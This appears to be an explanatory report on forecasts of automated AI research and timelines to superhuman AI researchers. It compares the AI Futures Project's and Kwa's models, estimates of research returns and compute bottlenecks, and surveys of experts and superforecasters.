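In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The team used today's coding uplift to set the curve's current position. To set the point where it reaches 100%, the team took the time horizon it thought an Automated Coder would need and estimated how much effective compute would produce that horizon. The model used the time horizon only for this step, but the date depended almost entirely on it.

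Faster coding doesn't speed up research in proportion. The team assumes that a hundred times as many coders working in parallel are worth about as much as one team working ten times faster, and that experiments still need chips. One parameter is how many times faster research would go if coding were unlimited but chips were as scarce as they are now. The team's 90% range for it runs from 2 to 201.

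The second stage is research judgement. The team assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's judgement improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher it overtakes. The company's judgement is the average across its researchers, so it rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers and much faster once everyone relies on the AI. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher.

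The third stage is the acceleration after that, which depends on whether AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 version, if only judgement were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but the doublings would come faster and faster in 38% of simulations. Computing power also keeps growing, so progress can be quick even without this runaway effect. With Lifland's inputs, the median run took about five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median, which allows for AI speeding up chip production, was two years.

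The team has also corrected the third stage in the other direction. In versions before August 2026, the simulated company could use a better training method without spending months training a new model with it. Adding the training time made very fast accelerations less likely.

### Kwa's eight inputs

Kwa merged coding and judgement into a single share, f, the fraction of AI research that AI can do. The model has two equations. In the first, S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is computing power:

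growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

When AI does half the work, people can concentrate on the other half, so L / (1 − f) doubles. The exponents α and ζ say how much extra labour and extra computing power contribute, and a larger β means that each further percentage gain in software takes more research. The second equation turns capability into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

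E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research, and v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. The curve is the same kind as METR's, with capability in place of task length.

| Input | Kwa's value |
|---|---|
| Software improvement, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of research automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software gains, β | 0.3 to 1 |
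| Combined returns to labour and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa calls these "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. A reader can roughly reproduce his date by hand. Suppose the share of the work AI could do, f, was 37.5% in January 2026, the middle of his range. The odds, f / (1 − f), were then 0.6 to 1. At 99% they are 99 to 1, which is 165 times higher. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5). With a slowness of 2.85, also the middle of the range, that multiplies the odds by about 2.5 every year, so they reach 99 to 1 after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The full model gives 2032 because it also includes ideas getting harder to find and chip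 growth slowing, which outweigh the help from AI.

The same calculation gives the end of 2028 if the slowness is 1.5, and spring 2034 if it is 4.2. In Kwa's own tests, too, this input and β affect the date most. The division between labour and computing power has little effect because both are growing fast.

Some evidence on the inputs has arrived since. According to METR's summary, Kwa argued in July that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. In his model, doubled productivity means that AI does half the work. The hand calculation gives about 48% for July, so by his estimate Anthropic was at or slightly ahead of the schedule, though it is one company and code is only part of research.

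Kwa meant several of his assumptions to be conservative. In his model, AI approaches 100% automation but never reaches it, and plentiful work of one kind can't make up for scarce work of another. If AI does half the coding instantly, output therefore doubles. The AI Futures Project's model allows a little substitution, and its formula gives 2.8 times as much coding in the same case. The gap grows quickly as people's share shrinks, and at 99% automation Kwa's formula gives 100 times as much coding while the AI Futures Project's gives 1,000 times.

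After trying several variations, Kwa concluded in the METR note that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he built his model from the AI Futures Model, with a similar loop and a similar path for computing power, so their agreement mainly shows that 25 of the parameters make little difference to the date. He also couldn't test the model against the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

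### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways of setting the far end of the coding curve. It calls the three methods anchors, and each member of the team gives them different weights.

The team's preferred measure is coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so the team extrapolates uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, the extra speed grows somewhat faster as AI gets close to doing all the coding, so the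 date is earlier.

Uplift is a better anchor than time horizon because forecasters are much less unsure about how much uplift the milestone requires. The full model's median for uplift at the milestone is 32 instead of 20, but using 32 in the simple calculation adds only three or four months. Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years adds 28 months, even at the faster rate in the table. The team also expects uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons, so it has less need to guess how the growth rate will change.

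This method depends on today's uplift, which nobody knows very well. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, from a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Using 1.04 in Kokotajlo's calculation moves the date to spring 2030, while using 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The staff's answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for the unusually strong model behind the latest answers lengthens that to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doublings took longer.

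Even so, companies and researchers can measure uplift better by running more studies, but no study can establish what a 125-year task is. Kwa had suggested in February that rough estimates of uplift would help estimate the date more precisely than time horizons. His estimate of 25% to 50% for current automation implies an uplift of between 1.33 and 2.

The revenue anchor extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading AI company's revenue to estimate what that revenue would be when an Automated Coder arrives. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. The team again has to guess the threshold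 for an Automated Coder, and it assumes that Anthropic's revenue growth will slow from its recent rate of ten times a year to five to seven times a year.

### What the ranges leave out

Unlike Kwa's model, the larger one can estimate what happens after coding is automated, because it separates coding from judgement, and its August version can also show how a limit on computing power would change the pace. But the added detail only helps if somebody can estimate the extra parameters. A parameter that could be 2 or 201 adds little information, and 33 parameters give a forecaster many chances to make a mistake without noticing. For the date alone, Kwa's model is the better starting point, because a reader can see which guesses produce 2032 and replace them.

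Both models produce a range by drawing different values for their parameters, so the range shows only how much the answer varies if the equations are right. Kwa's range leaves out more uncertainty because he gave labour and computing power a single path each, so none of his runs includes a collapse in investment or a shortage of chips. He also drew the other inputs independently, although slow automation might go along with software that is hard to improve.

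The training-time correction shows how this can matter. The forecasting model had no parameter for the months a company needs to train a new AI model, so no range for its 33 parameters could have included that time. In August, the team made another such correction, because the model had treated current progress as if people were doing all the research. This made its dates too early once AI's help was no longer negligible. Mistakes that make the dates too late are equally possible, as the team found in November.

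Forecasters can allow for this by not fully trusting the model. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. A forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model is badly wrong, and that an Automated Coder by then would be only 20% likely in that case. Her forecast should be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, which is 60%. Halstead reached the same 60% by judgement, and he also lowered the model's figure for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If the forecaster thought a badly wrong model was as likely to give dates that are too late as too early, she would replace the 20% with a figure nearer 70%, and her forecast would stay close to the model's.

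## Would automated research speed itself up?

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Project's model both depend on a guess about what happens to AI research once AI does most of it. In both models, each improvement in AI adds research labour but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If the first effect is larger, progress speeds up even without more human researchers or chips, and if the second is larger, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues weighed the two effects in September 2026. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it suggests that an intelligence explosion is possible.

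### Better AI, more researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be from the output of OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

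Better software then enlarges the workforce without new chips. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and a substantial part of the fall came from software. Chan and colleagues expect a fully automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years, even at the current pace of improvement. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

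Using AI to build better AI doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve, or some other input could run short. Engineers use good chips to design better ones, yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

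### Returns to research effort

Economists have a standard formula for innovation. Let A be the level of a company's software, so that if A doubles, the company gets the same result from half the computing power. Let E be the amount of research labour. Then

increase in A per month = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 1, doubling the level of the software halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. Ord (2026) gives the two exponents the same meanings in *The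 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and calls them the stepping-on-toes and fishing-out effects. Kwa's β also measures how quickly good ideas run out.

When AI does all the research, E depends on A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

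where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise gives different numbers.)

The formula also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β at 1 and the first doubling time at 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace that Chan and colleagues also use.

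| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for five doublings | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Months until the formula gives infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 30.3 | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 17.4 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

A loop with r below 1 loses speed over time, but it can do so gradually. At r = 0.8, software still improves 32-fold in two and a half years, and its growth rate takes more than 22 years to fall to a tenth of its initial value. The results also depend on the starting pace. The table uses today's pace, but a company that had just gained millions of automated researchers would probably already be moving faster.

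The last column can't be literally true. If each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 35 months, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one. But software can't become infinitely good, so r must fall below 1 at some point. The formula also assumes that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

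Economists developed the formula for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that extending the formula to an explosion in the number of researchers is implausible. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for that weaker than it looks.

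### How good the estimates of r are

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow down.

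These figures come from limited data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. They had only an average rate of improvement for each field's results, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Paper counts also miss ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision. If the outside fields grew more slowly than the one being measured, leaving them out makes the estimate of r too low.

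Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. They estimated how fast OpenAI's research staff and computing power grew after the release of ChatGPT, and compared this with the growth in software efficiency. In their units, computing power grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. Computing power made up about two-thirds of the spending, so the average weighted by spending is 1.15. Efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, and dividing that by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, this time just below the threshold.

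Companies made these software gains while using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and some of the gains may depend on that growth. If so, with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the estimates. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, and including them would raise r.

Chan and colleagues average the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. The formula gives infinitely fast progress only two months later, so by month 17 it is close to the point where it must fail.

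The 17-month figure is also less reliable than r. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They can't estimate λ and β well separately, and hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable. But r only determines whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, r is still 1.39, but progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, it takes 44 months.

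The value of the extra labour is also uncertain. A company can use better software to run more copies of an AI or to train a smarter one. For the second case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the improvement, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models that treat the two uses as interchangeable, because such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. If they couldn't, making AI smarter is worth more than the proportional assumption allows, and a company can't make up for mediocre automated researchers by running many of them.

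### Chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, then whether research speeds itself up depends on r. Otherwise, millions of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Above 1, labour can largely replace chips. Below 1, a shortage of chips holds research back, and runaway software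 progress is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so that a company needs a number of near-frontier experiments, which have been getting more expensive relative to pay. Under that assumption, the same observations gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

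Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and automated researchers might get better at it, but Chan and colleagues say that only more data can settle the question. The data on computing power for research are weak too. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that each company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's results wouldn't be affected if the true ratio was different but constant, though they could be if it changed over the years.

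Between the two extremes, more labour always helps, but it helps less if computing power stays the same. Ho and Whitfill work out one such case, in which r is multiplied by the share of research that labour contributes, about a third. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.63, all below 1.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a stricter case, in which chips and labour are somewhat poor substitutes. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. This ceiling is very sensitive to how poor the substitutes are. If both inputs count equally, it is 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The ceiling is 32 at Davidson's example value of ρ = −0.2, 1,024 at −0.1 and 2 at −1. Even a ceiling of 30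 would allow two and a half years of progress in a month, so a shortage of chips could rule out endless acceleration and still allow an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

The chips needed for large training runs may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the software used in the main training run has been improving about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better methods help only in larger models, automated researchers could have to wait for more chips before using the methods they find. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

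### Data, and work that AI can't do

The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and coding, companies have worked around this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI agent can change code and quickly measure the effect. It is less suited to biology and other fields that need slow or costly experiments.

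How much this slows the loop depends on how much software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher, Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it does. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text for the main training run gives a one-time gain, while AI could help produce the training exercises that come afterwards. If so, automated researchers could improve the data too.

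The difference between fields could also make the acceleration uneven. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow abilities feed back into it. AI could become extremely good at optimising AI code and make breakthroughs in mathematics while improving slowly at less well-defined work. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all fields, though a narrow system might discover methods that help in other fields.

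The parts of AI research that AI can't speed up limit how much it can speed up the whole. If AI speeds up only the coding, for example, researchers still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining work too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

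Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to apple-picking robots that take the low-hanging fruit and can't reach the rest. Researchers who ask agents to optimise an algorithm have often found that progress is quick at first and then stalls. This pattern is good evidence about today's agents, but each new model may be able to find improvements that earlier ones couldn't.

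Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that tasks AI can't do yet don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over fast enough. Their simulation includes a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. As with the simpler formula, infinite growth means that the model breaks down after a period of very rapid growth. The simulation can't show which tasks will stay hard to automate or for how long, and Chan and colleagues found no data on that.

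### Waiting for the next model

Like the AI Futures Project's model before August 2026, the simple formula leaves out the time a company needs to train a new model. Ord shows that progress can become infinite by a definite date, as the formula implies when r is above 1, only if the generation time, meaning the time for one trip round the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time never falls below six months, two years contain only four generations, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large each is. Progress could still keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, and Ord calls this the default form of faster-than-exponential growth.

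Ord illustrates a shrinking generation time with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles in two years and AI then does the work of doubling it again, the AI runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real loop could keep shortening like this. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those are a small part of the system and the gains would soon run out. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades.

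Ord finds it plausible that each generation would instead improve on the last by about the same percentage. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened the time each generation took, continue at a steady but much faster rate once that time could shrink no further, and level off as AI approached some limit. The steady phase could still be faster than any past progress in AI.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much the wait between generations limits growth. He adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare how strongly a gain in AI's research ability feeds into further gains with how quickly research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one generation to the next. If it is 1.5, the gain can grow by at most half per generation, however many researchers and chips the company has. That is a factor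 of at most 2.25 a year if generations are six months apart, or about 130 if they are one month apart.

Companies can shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently so that a model reaches the same level sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either can help.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

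Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI's abilities, and how much those abilities rise with better software. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

For the first quantity they use 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, because multiplying effective compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no data on the second quantity, so they calculate that it would need to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would then have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching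 to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

They then roughly estimate how much speedup each point has brought. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that compounds at 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the speedup per point even lower.

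The comparison between 9% and 15% is much less decisive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of the process is counted. If research effort still triples, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, and 9% is enough. With the 2.5-fold figure for the largest training runs, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

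The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point on the index is probably worth more than 9%. Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two of Cunningham's team, gives several reasons why an acceleration could fizzle out, but finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

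In Burtsev's model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so AI can improve very quickly while that number is below 1 and each gain is worth less than the last. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices a change of pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. This is evidence of strong feedback, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding chips.

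An acceleration that sustains itself may still be temporary. In Burtsev's main example, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. If the feedback stayed constant at twice the strength needed to sustain the acceleration at the start, gains would stop growing halfway to the limit. A new scientific approach could move the limit further away.

Companies also learn from each other, which can make the loop stronger across the industry than within any one company. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further gain at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each gain would lead to a total of 1.1 further gains.

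Progress in AI can also feed back more slowly through chips, because better AI can design better chips and earn revenue to pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model accelerated through improving judgement alone in 38% of simulations, somewhat below Forethought's software figure. Both software figures are close to even odds, and they concern what is technically possible, before any deliberate slowdown.

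AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. To improve their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how the companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, which nobody outside the companies knows. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track their number of researchers and how they divide computing power (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026).

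| Factor | Effect on progress after automation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger automated workforce | Speeds it up | Good that the workforce would be huge, weak on how much the extra labour is worth |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Slows it down, and outweighs the extra labour if r is below 1 | Strong in other industries; for AI, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 |
| AI getting smarter as well as more numerous | Speeds it up | Mostly argument, with few data |
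| Scarce chips for experiments | Slows it down or caps the pace | Mixed: the same 27 observations support opposite answers |
| Software gains that need larger training runs | Slows it down | Moderate, but the cause is in dispute |
| Scarce data | Slows it down, least in coding and mathematics | Mixed |
| Tasks that resist automation | Slows it down or ends a growth spurt | Informal observation and theory; no data on which tasks will last |
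| Limits on how many researchers can work at once | Slows it down | Strong that limits exist, none on where they are |
| Long training runs | Caps the pace | Strong that a minimum time matters, none on how short it could become |
| Gains spreading between companies | Speeds it up | Clear that ideas spread, but only theory on whether that is enough |
| Better chips, and revenue that pays for more of them | Speeds it up, more slowly than software | Good that revenue already pays for some chips, weak on the long-run effect |

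## What surveys and panels of experts say

AI companies hold much of the evidence on how fast automated research would go, and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. So researchers have also asked people who know the field what they expect. Most of the answers are later than the AI Futures Project's dates, some by decades. But the surveys ask different questions of different people.

### A panel that says 2050

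The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began collecting forecasts from a standing group of experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 members: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute sends out five or six questions a month, pays each expert up to $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

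Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each of these occupations. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

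The panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such AI existed. The median estimate was 80% among both the experts and the superforecasters. Members also estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

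The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, which leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. A forecaster who held all the experts' median views would put the chance by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. Her overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so her median would be around 2057. Her chance by 2039 would be 20%.

The AI Futures Project gave its closest milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from the questions. The panel's milestone requires that customers can buy the AI and that a majority recognises it, so it could come well after a company first has such a system. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, but the institute lists no such condition, so the panel's experts may have allowed for regulation or war.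 They also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. These differences could easily explain a gap of several years, but probably not one of more than two decades.

The panel's 2050 date is for a milestone that covers far more than AI research, so it isn't a forecast of when AI research will be automated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* surveyed the panel on that subject in November and December 2025, but only indirectly, and its main results are about coding tests, hiring, data centres and company valuations. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15.

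The experts' forecast of company value per employee shows that they expected gradual change. Leading AI companies were worth about $14.2 million per employee in late 2025, and the median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, a rise of about 40% in five years. If AI were doing nearly all of the research by then, companies could grow much faster than their staff, and value per employee would probably rise much more.

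The panel's views also change slowly. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey, about how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers changed more, with 15% of participants raising their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

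### How the wording moves the date

A much larger survey shows how much the wording of a question can change the dates researchers give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The results appeared in a journal two years later. The survey's forecasts are now out of date, but no other study has tested the effect of wording on so many AI researchers.

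Some of the researchers forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though jobs are made up of tasks and AI that can do every task should be able to do every job at about the same time.

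Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks. Before answering the question about jobs, people gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have pushed their dates later. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

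The form of the answer mattered too. Half of the researchers estimated the probability of the event by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half gave the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the first group's estimates reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. Asking about a date 50 years away may have led the first group to give later forecasts, because people may treat the years in a question as a hint about the sensible range.

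The figure of 2047 combines both groups. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves and found where the average crossed 50%. The result isn't a typical researcher's answer, and a different mix of questions would have changed it. The institute's panel gives dates for fixed probabilities, the form that produced the earlier dates in 2023, so the form of the question probably doesn't explain why the panel's dates are so late.

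AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the new dates. The table shows the year in which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey taken | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job | Gap in years |
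|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, but they are still more than half a century apart. The newest answers were collected 21 months before they were published, when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

People also misstate the wording of surveys when they cite them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the 69-year gap as an example of how much wording matters. But it describes the milestone for tasks as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is much easier than the survey's milestone of doing every task better and more cheaply, and a long gap would be unsurprising if the survey had asked about the easier one.

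The 2023 survey also asked about an intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of a dramatic acceleration was 20% within two years of machines doing every task, and 80% within 30 years. The different deadlines may explain part of the gap between the first two answers. Some people may also find an argument convincing without expecting its conclusion to come true soon.

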